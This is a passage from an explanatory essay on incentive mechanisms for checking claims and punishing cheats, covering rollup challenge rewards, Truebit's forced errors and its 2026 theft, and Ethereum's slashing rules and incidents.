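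Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also pointed out that drivers choose how fast to go, not just whether to speed. If both sides can adjust by small degrees, heavier penalties affect offending even without a binding policy. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) had likewise concluded that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases. Tsebelis answered in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one of which gave the players several strategies, and again found that penalties changed only the behaviour of the police. Franckx's own model partly reconciles the two sides. When inspectors cannot bind themselves to a policy, small changes in fines do not affect an offender's choices, but large enough changes shift the offender's level of compliance.

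Critics also objected in 1990 that Tsebelis had modelled a single encounter. Police who face the same drivers every week have a reason to patrol on quiet days, because drivers will notice if the patrols stop.

Much therefore depends on whether the inspector can keep a promise to inspect. An agency with a fixed quota of visits can do so fairly easily, because outsiders can count the visits. This is harder for an anonymous checker on a blockchain, because outsiders can't tell whether it verified a true claim or ignored it. It posts nothing in either case.

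### Cheats who challenge themselves

Paying checkers out of the cheat's bond also assumes that the cheat and the checker are different parties. On a blockchain, anyone can open several accounts that look independent, known as Sybil identities, and a cheat can use one to collect the reward for catching itself.

*Hollow Victory* (Lee 2025) describes how a cheat can take the reward meant for an honest checker. Suppose the rules give 90 per cent of a forfeited bond to the first challenger who wins. A cheat posts a false claim with a $1 million bond, and an honest checker challenges it. The cheat then challenges the claim from a second account. Because it controls both sides of that dispute, it can make the second account win before the honest checker does. The second account collects $900,000, so the attempt costs the cheat $100,000 plus fees, and the honest checker gets nothing for its work.

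The cheat can't steal from the bridge this way, because the false claim still fails. But the tactic makes delay and harassment much cheaper than the size of the bond suggests, and honest checkers learn from it that catching fraud doesn't pay. Lee found that most rollups promised nearly all of the forfeited bond to the challenger. Among the leading rollups, only Arbitrum promised as little as 1 per cent, so a cheat there would recover very little.

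A cheat without a second account could auction the right to win the dispute first. It would set up a contract that takes bids from challengers, and put down a deposit to guarantee that the highest bidder's dispute finishes first. Challengers who lose the race get nothing, so they bid almost the full reward, and the money goes to the cheat. The more challengers compete, the higher they bid and the less the cheat loses. The auction is less of a threat than the second account, though, because it needs willing bidders. Lee calculates that n challengers will take part only if their valuations of the prize differ by more than n + 1 times the cost of bidding. Valuations may not differ that much among challengers who run the same software and want the same prize.

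Lee proposes two remedies. The contract could hold the reward in escrow until the whole dispute period ends and then divide it by a rule fixed in advance, so finishing first would give no advantage. Alternatively, challengers could submit sealed decisions and reveal them later, so a cheat could not respond to an honest challenge by rushing in its own. With escrow, others can still copy a challenge as soon as they see it, and sealed decisions need extra transactions.

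### Burning part of the bond and paying many winners

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, asked whether any reward rule can ensure that, when fraud occurs, no honest challenger loses money and the cheat loses at least a set fraction of its bond. If only one challenger can win, the answer depends on who decides the order of challenges.

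- If the cheat sells priority, its accomplices can outbid everyone, because their payments come back to the group. Honest challengers never win and lose whatever they spent on finding the fraud.
- If the operators who assemble blocks sell priority, competition pushes the price up to nearly the whole value of the prize. The winner has too little left to cover the cost of finding the fraud.
- If the order is random, each of N challengers wins one time in N, so the reward has to cover all N challengers' costs of finding the fraud. It must keep growing as more people check.

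Their alternative pays every valid challenger an equal share and burns (destroys) the rest of the bond. Let D be the cheat's bond, s the share of it that goes to challengers and c the most that a challenge can cost. Of N challengers, A are the cheat's accomplices. An honest challenger breaks even if sD/N is at least c. The accomplices recover a fraction A/N of the payout, so the cheat's side loses D(1 − sA/N). If this loss must be at least a fraction η of the bond, both conditions hold when

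Nc / D ≤ s ≤ (1 − η)N / A,

and s cannot be more than 1.

Suppose 100 challengers contest a $1 million bond. Forty are the cheat's accomplices, and each challenger has costs of up to $2,000. If the designer wants to cover those costs and make the cheat lose at least 70 per cent of its bond, the contract can pay the challengers between 20 and 75 per cent of it. If it pays half, each challenger receives $5,000, the accomplices take back $200,000 and the cheat's side loses $800,000, not counting fees.

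The contract must have room for every valid challenge before the dispute period ends. The accomplices must also be a minority. Lee and colleagues assume they are, but a cheat with enough money can register more of them. The paper describes the required bond as "scale-free" because, in one range of cases, it depends on the number of accomplices, not the number of challengers. But in that range the accomplices make up at least a fixed proportion of the challengers, so the two numbers grow together. The bond can never be smaller than Nc, the combined cost of all the challenges.

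Burning also weakens the motive to check. If the checker in the two-player game receives only 1 per cent of the $1 million bond, false claims become ten times as common, at one in 110,000. Even under the best split, nobody earns anything from the bond when all the claims are true, so the verifier's dilemma remains.

### Paying for attention

Truebit addressed the dilemma by deliberately arranging for some claims to be false, so that checkers had something to find. An attention test pays checkers for doing the work even when every claim is true, or fines them for not doing it. The difficulty is proving that a checker has done a calculation whose answer is about to become public.

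Mamageishvili and Felten's version takes four steps:

1. The asserter publishes the inputs to the calculation and a locked random number, but not the answer.
2. Each checker works out the answer and feeds it into a scrambling function, together with the random number and its own secret key. If the output falls below a threshold, the checker must post a short message.
3. The asserter reveals its answer, which the checkers can dispute in the usual way.
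4. If a checker posted a message when it shouldn't have, or failed to post one when it should, the asserter can unlock the random number and prove it to the contract. The asserter gets half of the checker's deposit, and the contract burns the rest.

A checker that skips the calculation can't tell whether it has to respond. Copying another checker's response doesn't help, because every checker has a different key.

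The tests can be rare. If a check costs $1 and the deposit is $100,000, the threat of a fine is enough to keep checkers checking as long as they have to respond to more than one in 100,000 claims. To sign up, they also need pay that covers the $1 and the return they lose on the deposit, which is another 57 cents per claim at 5 per cent a year and one claim an hour. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that the cheapest scheme would require no deposit and pay very large prizes very rarely, so that the average payment just covered the cost of checking. But a checker with no deposit could respond every time without checking and wait for a prize, so some deposit still seems necessary.

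*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lottery for paid checkers, or "watchtowers", each with a deposit. A watchtower runs a batch of transactions and records the intermediate states, called the execution trace. It combines a fingerprint of the trace with its secret key to draw a lottery number, and wins a bounty if the number is low enough. For checking to be worthwhile, the bounty must be more than the cost of checking divided by the chance of winning, so a watchtower that spends $1 on a batch and wins one draw in fifty needs a bounty of more than $50. Other watchtowers can check a winner's number against their own copy of the fingerprint, and a winner whose number fails the check loses its deposit.

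If the watchtowers act independently, each does best by working, whatever the others do. The scheme is weaker when they collude. They could all agree to submit the same invented fingerprint and post deposits with a contract that punishes anyone who submits a real one. If every watchtower joined, nobody would expose the fakes, and all of them would earn more than by working. Sheng and colleagues add a reward for members who secretly report such an agreement. The others could tell that somebody had betrayed them but not who, which makes the agreement risky to start. In a trial on an Ethereum test network, ten operators on three continents watched two rollups.

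### One operator, many identities

Neither the lottery nor the whistleblower's reward prevents one operator from registering twenty watchtowers and running the calculation once for all of them. The operator has done the work and broken no rule, but the rollup has paid twenty times for one check. If the operator's computer fails or the operator takes a bribe, all twenty watchtowers fail.

In October 2026 Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, calculated how many independent operators a reward can support. Let c be the cost of running a node, which an operator pays once, and d the cost of each identity that it registers. Suppose A operators have one identity each and share a total reward that doesn't fall as identities are added. If each makes a profit of m after paying d but before paying c, the total reward is A(d + m). An operator that registered a second identity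 would then collect at least 2/(A + 1) of that total, at an extra cost of d. It has no reason to do so only if m(A − 1) ≤ 2d. Since m must be at least c for anyone to take part,

A ≤ 1 + 2d / c.

If identities are cheap compared with nodes, extra money attracts more identities from existing operators and not more operators.

In Proof of Diligence, an operator needs little more than another deposit to add an identity, because every identity can use the same fingerprint. TRACE, an earlier design by Anchuri, requires more separate work per identity. The operator must prove for each identity that it knows the whole trace, not just the fingerprint. It builds each proof by repeatedly folding the trace in half, with multipliers that depend on the identity's public key, so it can share only part of the work between identities. The lottery number comes from the finished proof, so the operator must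 compute a proof for every identity on every block, whether or not that identity wins. A longer trace makes each proof take more computation.

Anchuri and colleagues, most of whom work at Offchain Labs, put the cost of running an Arbitrum One node at $1.00 an hour.

| Values in the trace | Rented machines per identity | Cost per identity per hour | Most operators supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>18</sup> (about 260,000) | 0.8 | $0.26 | 1 |
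| 2<sup>20</sup> (about 1 million) | 2.9 | $0.91 | 2 |
| 2<sup>22</sup> (about 4 million) | 11.6 | $3.61 | 8 |
| 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) | 46 | $14.27 | 29 |

The default trace length is 2<sup>20</sup>, so rewards that don't fall as identities are added can sustain at most two independent operators. With the longest trace, they can sustain 29, at a monthly cost of about $10,400 for each identity and $301,000 in total. Almost all of that money pays for computation whose only use is to make identities expensive.

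A reward that falls once there are too many identities is cheaper. In one example, each identity receives 63 − 2x dollars an hour, where x is the number of identities. At the default trace length, this supports 30 operators with one identity each. Each receives $3 an hour, for a total of $90 an hour or about $66,000 a month. If an operator added a second identity, the reward would fall to $1 per identity, and the operator's profit of $1.09 an hour would become a loss. Paying five of the operators to keep the bond for a BoLD dispute ready would add $308 an hour, bringing the total to about $3.5 million a year.

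The same rule makes sabotage cheap, because an attacker could reduce everyone's pay to nothing by running two extra identities for less than $3 an hour. The rule also doesn't guarantee 30 operators. Fifteen operators with two identities each would make $3.18 an hour apiece, and none could make more by adding or dropping an identity. The rollup would pay the same $90 an hour for half as many independent checkers, and the blockchain's records would still show 30 identities.

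## Truebit: deliberate errors that keep checkers at work

Attention tests require checkers to prove that they did a calculation, whereas Truebit, an older design, gives them real errors to find. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) set out to let Ethereum contracts pay anonymous strangers who care only about profit for computations too large to run on Ethereum itself. They thought it unrealistic to assume that even one honest volunteer would check every answer, and paying people to check doesn't ensure that they look carefully.

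Truebit pays checkers for finding errors. In about one task in a thousand, it orders the party doing the calculation to submit a wrong answer, called a forced error. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea to two Ethereum researchers, Vitalik Buterin and Vlad Zamfir.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a customer, the "task giver", wants a calculation that takes $10 of computing time.

1. The task giver posts the task, a reward of at least $10 and a tax of between 500 and 5,000 per cent of the computing cost, which is $50 to $500 here. The contract holds the reward in escrow and puts the tax into a jackpot fund.
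2. Parties who have posted deposits apply to do the work, and a lottery picks one of them as the "solver". Each applicant has already chosen a secret random number and published its fingerprint. The fingerprint commits the applicant to the number without revealing it.
3. The solver does the calculation and publishes two more fingerprints, one of the correct answer and one of a wrong answer.
4. Ethereum's next block appears. The solver combines its secret number with the block's fingerprint, and if the result falls below a threshold, the error is forced. The solver then names one of its two fingerprints as its answer. It must name the wrong one if the error is forced and the correct one if not.
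5. Checkers who have posted deposits do the calculation themselves. Any checker who disagrees with the solver posts a concealed challenge. Others can post decoys that look the same, so nobody can profit by copying a challenge.
6. When the time for challenges runs out, the checkers reveal which challenges were real. The solver reveals its secret number, and the contract works out whether the error was forced.

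If nobody challenges a correct answer, the solver collects the reward. If somebody challenges an answer and no error was forced, the two sides play a halving game like Arbitrum's. A checker who loses forfeits its deposit, half to the solver and half to the jackpot fund. If the solver loses, up to half of its deposit is used to pay the challengers and refund the task giver's tax, and the rest goes to the jackpot fund.

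If the error was forced, the solver has to reveal its other answer, so the task giver still gets a correct result. The challengers win the jackpot.

The order of the steps keeps the forced error secret. The solver commits to both answers before the deciding block exists, so it can't apply only for tasks with forced errors, and a task giver can't design a task to produce one. Checkers can see the block but not the solver's secret number. They also can't spot a forced error by looking at the answer, because they see only its fingerprint.

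The secret number also protects the solver from punishment. The contract compares it with the fingerprint that the solver published before the task began, which proves that the solver didn't choose the number afterwards to excuse a wrong answer. The solver keeps its deposit and loses the ordinary reward, but automatically receives a share of the jackpot, as if it had challenged its own answer. Since more challengers would reduce that share, the solver has a reason to keep the error secret.

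### What a checker earns

A checker's rare jackpots have to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. In the two-player game, if a check costs C, finding an error earns R and missing one loses L, then checking always pays when the frequency of errors is above C/(R + L). Truebit introduces errors deliberately, so checkers have a reason to check every answer even if no solver ever cheats.

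Truebit doesn't fine checkers who miss an error, so L is zero. If a check costs $10 and one task in 1,000 has an error, the reward has to be more than $10,000 to cover the cost of checking. At the lowest tax rate, 1,000 tasks bring in $50,000. A checker who won all of that would average $50 a task for $10 of work.

In practice, a checker has to share. If challengers divided a fixed jackpot equally, one of them could collect several shares by challenging under several names. Truebit therefore halves the jackpot for each extra challenger. If J is the full jackpot and there are k challengers, they share a total of

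J / 2<sup>k − 1</sup>.

With n other challengers, someone using one identity receives J / ((n + 1)2<sup>n</sup>). Using two identities brings in J / ((n + 2)2<sup>n</sup>), which is always less. (Teutsch and Reitwießner's step-by-step protocol has a milder version, which pays J / 2<sup>k − 1</sup> to each challenger. A second identity then adds nothing, because it brings two payments of half the size.)

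The table shows a checker's average profit per $10 task under the stricter rule, before transaction fees. It assumes that J equals the tax collected between forced errors and that the solver's automatic share counts as one challenge.

| Outside checkers | Share of J for each | Profit at 500% tax | Profit at 5,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | $2.50 | $115.00 |
| 2 | 1/12 | −$5.83 | $31.67 |
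| 3 | 1/32 | −$8.44 | $5.63 |
| 4 | 1/80 | −$9.38 | −$3.75 |

Raising the tax tenfold supports three outside checkers instead of one. Planting errors more often wouldn't help by itself. With two checkers at the lower tax, each wins $4,167, so checking would be profitable only if errors occurred in more than one task in 417. But the same tax would then have to fund more jackpots, making each smaller.

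In their security estimate, Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that the tax can pay for six checkers per task, one of whom may be working for the attacker. The other five choose tasks at random, so the chance that all five miss a given false answer is below e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.7 per cent. By the formula for reversible gains, a deposit would then deter false answers worth up to about 147 times the deposit.

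If six checkers and the solver always shared the jackpot, J, each would receive J/448, and J would have to be $4.48 million for them to break even on a $10 task. The contract would pay out only $70,000 of that each time the jackpot was shared, which a 700 per cent tax would cover. But Truebit limits the jackpot to a third of the fund, so the fund would have to hold at least $13.4 million to secure $10 calculations.

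Deposits must exceed the average jackpot per task plus the cost of a halving game. At the lower tax, that average is $50 if only one challenger claims the jackpot. With smaller deposits, a solver could submit wrong answers for every task and wait for a forced error, or a checker could challenge everything. These deposits don't reflect what a false answer might be worth outside Truebit. Teutsch and Reitwießner accept that the system can't determine this value, and leave task givers to demand larger deposits when more is at stake.

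### Irregular pay and ways to cheat the jackpot

A checker who checks every task has a 37 per cent chance of finding no forced error in 1,000 tasks, after spending $10,000, and a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 3,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected that checkers might need higher pay than solvers for the same computing, because their income would be irregular. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, argue that checkers would form pools to even out their income. If pool members agreed not to challenge each other, a dishonest member could submit a false answer without any challenge from the rest.

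Halving the jackpot also gives attackers a way to destroy it. An attacker who finds a forced error can challenge it a hundred times. These challenges are correct, so the attacker forfeits no deposits, but the jackpot shrinks to practically nothing. Honest checkers get no reward and may leave. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that the remaining checkers pick tasks at random, so that the attacker can't predict which false answers will escape detection.

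*Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, 2019) describes a cheaper version of the attack that needs only a threat. The attacker announces that whenever a task of a certain kind turns out to contain a forced error, it will challenge that task about 100 times. Checkers who believe this have no reason to check those tasks, so the attacker can submit a false answer to one of them.

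A solver can also collude with checkers by telling them when they can skip checking. If it publishes its secret number early, everyone can see that no jackpot is available. A later patch lets anyone report a leaked number and collect half of the solver's deposit. The contract burns the other half and draws a new solver. A solver that confides in a checker therefore risks being reported for the reward.

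A solver could also cheat by preparing two wrong answers and waiting for a forced error. Checkers would challenge the first answer to win the jackpot but had no such reason to challenge the second, so the contract would accept it as the correction. The patched rules require checkers to state which of the two answers they dispute before they know which one the solver will name.

Other attacks target the jackpot money. A solver could pay Ethereum's block producers to discard any block that didn't give it a forced error, which would be profitable once the jackpot was worth more than about 1,000 block rewards. The solver would have to show them its secret number, so the reward for reporting leaks also helps defend against this attack. Alternatively, a group could repeatedly challenge the same forced errors under many names, which would keep most of the money in the fund and let the group claim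 a much larger jackpot later. In response, Teutsch and Reitwießner capped the jackpot at a fixed amount. The cap also limits the size of the tasks that Truebit can secure, because larger tasks need larger jackpots.

Teutsch and colleagues proposed removing the fund and having the contract create new Truebit tokens, called TRU, whenever it owed a reward. They worried about a "jackpot spiral", in which a fall in the fund's value would make some tasks infeasible, applications that relied on those tasks would fail, and those failures would lower the token's price further.

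They also describe an attack that uses tasks whose data only the task giver has. Nobody else can check these tasks, so the task giver can also act as solver and checker, submitting larger and larger tasks until Truebit forces an error. In their example, the size doubles each time. With a jackpot of 1,000 times the task's cost, raising the cost by 0.2 per cent each time would be enough for the jackpot to cover everything spent so far, although the attacker could still run out of money during a long wait.

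### Several solvers instead of planted errors

In Koch and Reitwießner's alternative, the contract picks at least two solvers at random from those with deposits and pays each the same fee. If their answers differ, the solvers play halving games until one answer is left, and the losers forfeit their deposits. Outsiders can still challenge an answer that all the solvers agree on. The scheme has no forced errors, jackpots or taxes.

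Solvers could save work by copying, so each has to supply a "proof of independent execution". As it runs the calculation, it fingerprints the state of the machine at every step and mixes its own secret into each fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints into one, which determines the step it must open for inspection. A solver that skipped the work couldn't know in advance which step to fake.

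Another solver's answer is therefore not enough to produce the proof. A solver could obtain the full list of machine states, but Koch and Reitwießner assume that sending it costs more than doing the calculation. A solver could also give its secret to whoever was doing the calculation, but anyone who learns the secret can report it and take half of the solver's deposit.

An attacker who controls a sixth of the solver accounts fills both places in at most 2.8 per cent of two-solver tasks, and all three places in less than 0.46 per cent of three-solver tasks. Koch and Reitwießner conclude that three solvers give about the same security as six checkers in the original design. Each task giver can choose how much security to pay for.

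These odds are less reassuring than they look, because solvers learn that they have been chosen before they answer. An attacker can answer honestly until it holds every place, and only then submit a false answer. Only an outside checker can then expose it, but outside checkers have no planted errors to find, so they face the verifier's dilemma again. Koch and Reitwießner acknowledge that pools could be more dangerous in their design, because it gives people little incentive to double-check the solvers. The proofs also don't stop one operator from running the calculation once for several of its own accounts, since it can safely share secrets among them.

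Teutsch and colleagues later proposed combining the two approaches. Each task would have to pass both a check by randomly chosen, evenly paid participants and a check with forced errors.

### The live system and the theft of January 2026

According to Rekt's *Big if TrueBit*, Truebit went live on Ethereum's main network on 26 April 2021. It was meant to be open to anyone, but Truebit's *FAQ* for this first version told would-be solvers and checkers to request access through a contact form. It is unclear whether the live system ever ordered a forced error or paid a jackpot. Truebit's *Overview* links to the white paper and mentions a mechanism that "incentivizes participation", but doesn't describe forced errors.

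The company has since moved to a different product, Truebit Verify, which it opened to all customers in November 2025. The product's *FAQ* describes a process closer to Koch and Reitwießner's. Randomly chosen computers do each task separately and submit encrypted answers. If the answers differ, Truebit decides who is right through its own "Control Node".

On 8 January 2026 a thief took 8,535 ETH, worth about $26 million, from a contract that sold new TRU tokens for ETH and bought tokens back at a much lower price. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the theft to an integer overflow, in which a number too large for its allotted space wraps round to a small one. The thief asked for so many tokens that the contract calculated a price of zero, then sold them back for the ETH in its reserve. A second attacker took about $224,000. Halborn's *Explained The Truebit Hack January 2026* notes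 that the contract was five years old and that its source code was not public.

Nobody submitted a false calculation to Truebit in this theft, so the theft is not evidence for or against forced errors. It does show that a program holding other people's money can lose it through one faulty addition, whatever incentives the people involved have.

The theft also exposed a weakness in Truebit's deposits. Truebit's *Don't just trust, verify* explains that computers joining Truebit Verify must lock up TRU tokens as collateral. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that the token's price fell from about $0.16 to less than $0.0001. A deposit of 100,000 TRU would have shrunk from about $16,000 to less than $10, leaving its owner with almost nothing to lose by cheating.

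### Planting violations to test inspectors

An inspectorate could borrow the idea of forced errors. Treaty members could authorise a small team to hide undeclared equipment at some sites due for inspection, and to give a neutral party a sealed list of the items and their locations. The neutral party would open the list after the inspectors reported. The list would protect a state that had hosted a test, as the secret number protects a solver. It would need to identify each item exactly, or a state caught in a real violation could claim it was a test.

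The same threshold indicates how often to plant violations. If a careful inspection costs an inspectorate $50,000 more than a careless one, and missing a planted violation costs it $1 million of its budget, careful inspection pays when more than one inspection in 20 contains a planted violation. This assumes that a careful inspection always finds the planted violation.

Planted violations would also give an estimate of p, the chance of detection used to set the deposit. If inspectors found 18 out of 20, the measured rate would be 90 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If the gain is reversible and no deposits are forfeited by mistake, the deposit needed would range from about 47 per cent of the gain down to about 1 per cent. Even 68 per cent might be too optimistic, because a government hiding a real violation could put far more effort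 into concealment than the team planting the tests.

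## Ethereum: slashing validators who contradict themselves

Arbitrum and Truebit rely on Ethereum to hold deposits and record each move in a dispute. Ethereum's own record depends on a much larger set of deposits. Since September 2022, the operators who maintain that record, called validators, have each had to stake (lock up) at least 32 ETH to earn rewards. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, put the total staked at roughly $100 billion.

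Validators take turns to propose blocks, and they vote on which blocks belong in the record. Slashing fines a validator that votes for two rival versions of the record. Without this penalty, a validator could safely vote for both, because a vote takes almost no computing. If enough others joined in, it could pay a seller in one version, collect the goods and switch to the other version, in which the payment never happened.

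### Two signatures are enough

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) introduced the voting rules behind Ethereum's system. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks now spaced about six and a half minutes apart. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target. If validators with two thirds of the stake vote for the same link from a justified source, the target becomes justified. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a two-thirds vote links it to the next checkpoint.

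eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter in an online guide to Ethereum, lists the offences. A validator must not:

- propose two different blocks for the same turn;
- cast two different votes for the same target height;
- cast a vote that surrounds another, such as one from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 8 and another from 5 to 6.

Only the holder of a validator's secret key can sign its messages, so two contradictory signed messages are enough to prove an offence. A program can check the signatures and compare a few numbers without establishing which message was right, what the operator intended or what was happening on the network. Buterin and Griffith dropped two earlier rules so that proof of an offence would not depend on the state of the chain. Ethereum's check is simpler than Arbitrum's, in which a referee has to run one step of a disputed calculation.

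Somebody has to find the contradiction, which can mean comparing new votes with a long history of old ones. The validator whose block includes the evidence receives 1/4,096 of the offender's stake, or about $14 for a 32-ETH validator at the late-2026 price. Ethereum's code also provides for a separate finder's reward, but eth2book explains that the network doesn't use it because a block's proposer could steal the report. The system needs only one watcher, and enough people seem to volunteer without that reward.

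### Why two final records incriminate a third of the stake

Suppose there are 900 validators with equal stakes, so a checkpoint needs 600 votes. If two rival checkpoints at height 10 each receive 600, that makes 1,200 votes from 900 validators. At least 300 of them must have voted for both, and their signatures prove it.

The rival checkpoints may be at different heights. Suppose validators finalise checkpoint 10 on branch A by casting 600 votes for a link from 10 to 11, and also finalise checkpoint 20 on branch B. A chain of links leads up to checkpoint 20 from a point before the branches split. If that chain includes a checkpoint at height 10 or 11, at least 300 validators voted for two targets at the same height. If it doesn't, one of its links must jump over both heights, for example from 8 to 13. That link also has 600 votes, so at least 300 validators voted both for it and for the link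 from 10 to 11, which it surrounds.

If two conflicting records both become final, validators with at least a third of the stake have broken a rule and left proof of it. Buterin and Griffith called this property accountable safety. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) notes that other researchers have checked the theorem with a computer proof assistant. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) uses a formal definition in which the proof must also not implicate any honest participant, except with negligible probability.

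### A penalty that grows with the number of offenders

In Buterin and Griffith's design, any offence cost the whole deposit. Ethereum now charges far less for an isolated one. The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 set the current rules, which appear in Ethereum's *Electra* specification. Ethereum expels the offender and takes money in three ways:

1. It immediately deducts 1/4,096 of the validator's stake. That is 0.0078 ETH for a stake of 32 ETH, and 0.5 ETH for 2,048 ETH, the most that Pectra lets one validator put to work.
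2. About 18 days later it deducts a correlation penalty. Let B be the validator's stake, T the total active stake and S the stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. The penalty is 3SB/T, up to a maximum of B.
3. For about 36 days the validator pays fines for missing votes. For a 32-ETH validator, eth2book put these at up to 0.083 ETH when Ethereum had 500,000 validators.

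The table assumes a total stake of 30 million ETH and leaves out the fines for missed votes.

| Stake slashed in the period | Share of total | Loss per 32-ETH validator | Loss for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ETH | 0.0001% | 0.008 ETH | 0.008 ETH |
| 300,000 ETH | 1% | 0.97 ETH | 9,073 ETH |
| 3 million ETH | 10% | 9.6 ETH | 901,000 ETH |
| 10 million ETH | 33.3% | 32 ETH | 10 million ETH |

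A careless operator with one validator loses about 0.02 per cent of its stake, plus the fines for missed votes. A coordinated group holding a third of all stake loses its entire stake, which is about $33 billion if the total is $100 billion. Splitting the stake among Sybil identities doesn't reduce the penalty, because the formula counts all the stake slashed in the period, whoever owns it.

The immediate penalty was once much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* puts it at 0.25 ETH at launch, rising to 0.5 ETH and then 1 ETH. At that last rate, a 2,048-ETH validator would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake. As a side effect, Pectra's cut made the immediate penalty equal to the reward for reporting an offence. An operator with two validators can therefore recover that penalty by having one report the other, though the correlation penalty and the fines remain.

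### Mostly mistakes, and one profitable attack

By February 2024 Ethereum had slashed 414 of about 1,174,000 validators, or one in 2,800, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. By September 2025 the number was still below 500, cryptonewz (2025) reported. Nearly all of these cases seem to have happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed, and the machines signed different messages.

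On 10 September 2025 Ethereum slashed 40 validators in two incidents. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traced 39 of them to Ankr, a staking company. These validators ran on SSV, a system that divides a validator's duties among several operators. During maintenance, Ankr started a second copy of them outside SSV. It shut down the affected operators within half an hour of the first alert, but the contradictory votes were already public. The 40th validator also signed two conflicting votes, and SSV Labs found no sign that its own software was responsible. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also blamed operator error.

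Operators like Ankr had nothing to gain, so these penalties are closer to mistaken forfeitures than to successful deterrence. Small penalties for isolated offences make such mistakes tolerable. In the earlier example, the contractor with the confidential files would post at most $150,000, but deterrence required $200,000. If an innocent mistake cost it only 1 per cent of the deposit, and selling the files still cost it the whole deposit, it would post up to $297,000 and deterrence would require only about $180,000. Ethereum can't tell a mistake from an attack either, so it uses the number of simultaneous offenders as a guide.

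That guide failed in April 2023, in the one known case of a deliberate offence. Some trading bots on Ethereum look for large orders, buy just ahead of them and sell just after. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem*, a newly registered validator placed orders as bait for these bots. When its turn came to propose a block, it requested one from a relay, an intermediary that keeps a block's contents hidden until the proposer signs for it. The validator signed an invalid header, so the relay couldn't publish the block, but it revealed the contents anyway. The validator then built its own block, which broke up the bots' trades and took about $20 million from them.

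Ethereum slashed the validator for signing two conflicting blocks. Unchained quoted a user who compared a $25 million profit with an $1,800 penalty and said "Sure, i'll take that trade". The gain was irreversible, so only a deposit at least as large could have deterred the offence. At the time, a validator's whole stake of 32 ETH was worth about $58,000. The Pectra upgrade has since reduced the immediate penalty for this offence to about $14.

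US prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud over the $25 million. A jury couldn't agree on a verdict in 2025, and a judge acquitted them in November 2026. 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese report of the ruling, explains that wire fraud requires deception and the judge found that the brothers had not lied. She did not consider whether they had acted properly or broken other laws. The prosecution therefore added no punishment to the penalty Ethereum had imposed.

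Slashing has caught hundreds of mistakes and one attacker, whom it failed to deter. No known case involves an attempt to finalise two records, the offence the largest penalties are meant for, so the figures don't show how well those penalties deter it.

### Harm without a contradiction

Validators can do a lot of damage without contradicting themselves, for example by leaving out other people's transactions or by not voting. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) examines attacks by validators who never break a slashing rule. Jones (2026) reported in *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* that the wallet provider MetaMask began to withdraw thousands of validators in October 2026 after their rewards went to an unexpected address. Slashing doesn't protect against this, because redirecting a reward doesn't require two conflicting votes.

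Silence is particularly hard to punish fairly, because a validator that refuses to vote looks the same as one with a broken connection. If more than a third of the stake stops voting, no new checkpoint can become final. Ethereum then applies an "inactivity leak", which drains the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of the remaining stake. The leak requires no proof of guilt. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) finds that malicious validators could use it to make honest ones lose stake, though the time this would take makes a serious attack unlikely.

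The leak also creates an exception to accountable safety. Suppose a network failure separates the 900 validators into two groups of 450. On each group's copy of the record, the leak drains the absent group's deposits. Once those deposits have fallen by half, the present group holds two thirds of the remaining stake and can finalise its own version. The two groups then have different final records, although no validator has signed a contradiction. Each group has lost half its stake, but only in the other group's version.

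### Leaving before the penalty arrives

A deposit deters only while it is locked up. Buterin and Griffith proposed holding a departing validator's stake for about four months, during which it could still be slashed. Pectra's rules also limit how quickly stake can leave. When 30 million ETH is staked, the limit is 256 ETH per checkpoint interval, or about 57,600 ETH a day, so a third of the stake would take 174 days to leave. A single validator can leave much sooner if there is no queue.

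Validators keep their old keys after withdrawing their deposits. If a group once held more than two thirds of the stake, it could use those keys to sign an alternative history from that time, with no deposits left to slash. To prevent this, Ethereum users' software refuses to reverse a finalized block. This works if users connect often enough to have already seen the real block, and Buterin and Griffith suggested connecting every month or two. Someone who has been away longer, or is joining for the first time, needs a trustworthy source for a recent checkpoint.

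### When slashing can make an attack expensive

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024), an attack counts as expensive only if the attacker loses money and honest participants don't. A fall in the currency's price doesn't qualify, because it hurts every holder. Without a penalty afterwards, an attacker pays only for tying up its capital. If capital costs 3 per cent a year, holding a third of a $100 billion stake for one day costs about $2.7 million, whereas forfeiting that third would cost about $33 billion.

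Budish and colleagues prove that whether slashing can impose this loss depends on the network and on how much of the stake the attacker controls.

**When some honest validators may be offline**, no design can guarantee the penalty against an attacker with half the stake, even if messages always arrive on time. The attacker can act as though it has never heard from the other half, build its own record in private and publish it later. A newcomer then sees two complete records, each backed by half the validators. Any rule that punished the attacker would punish honest validators if the roles were reversed.

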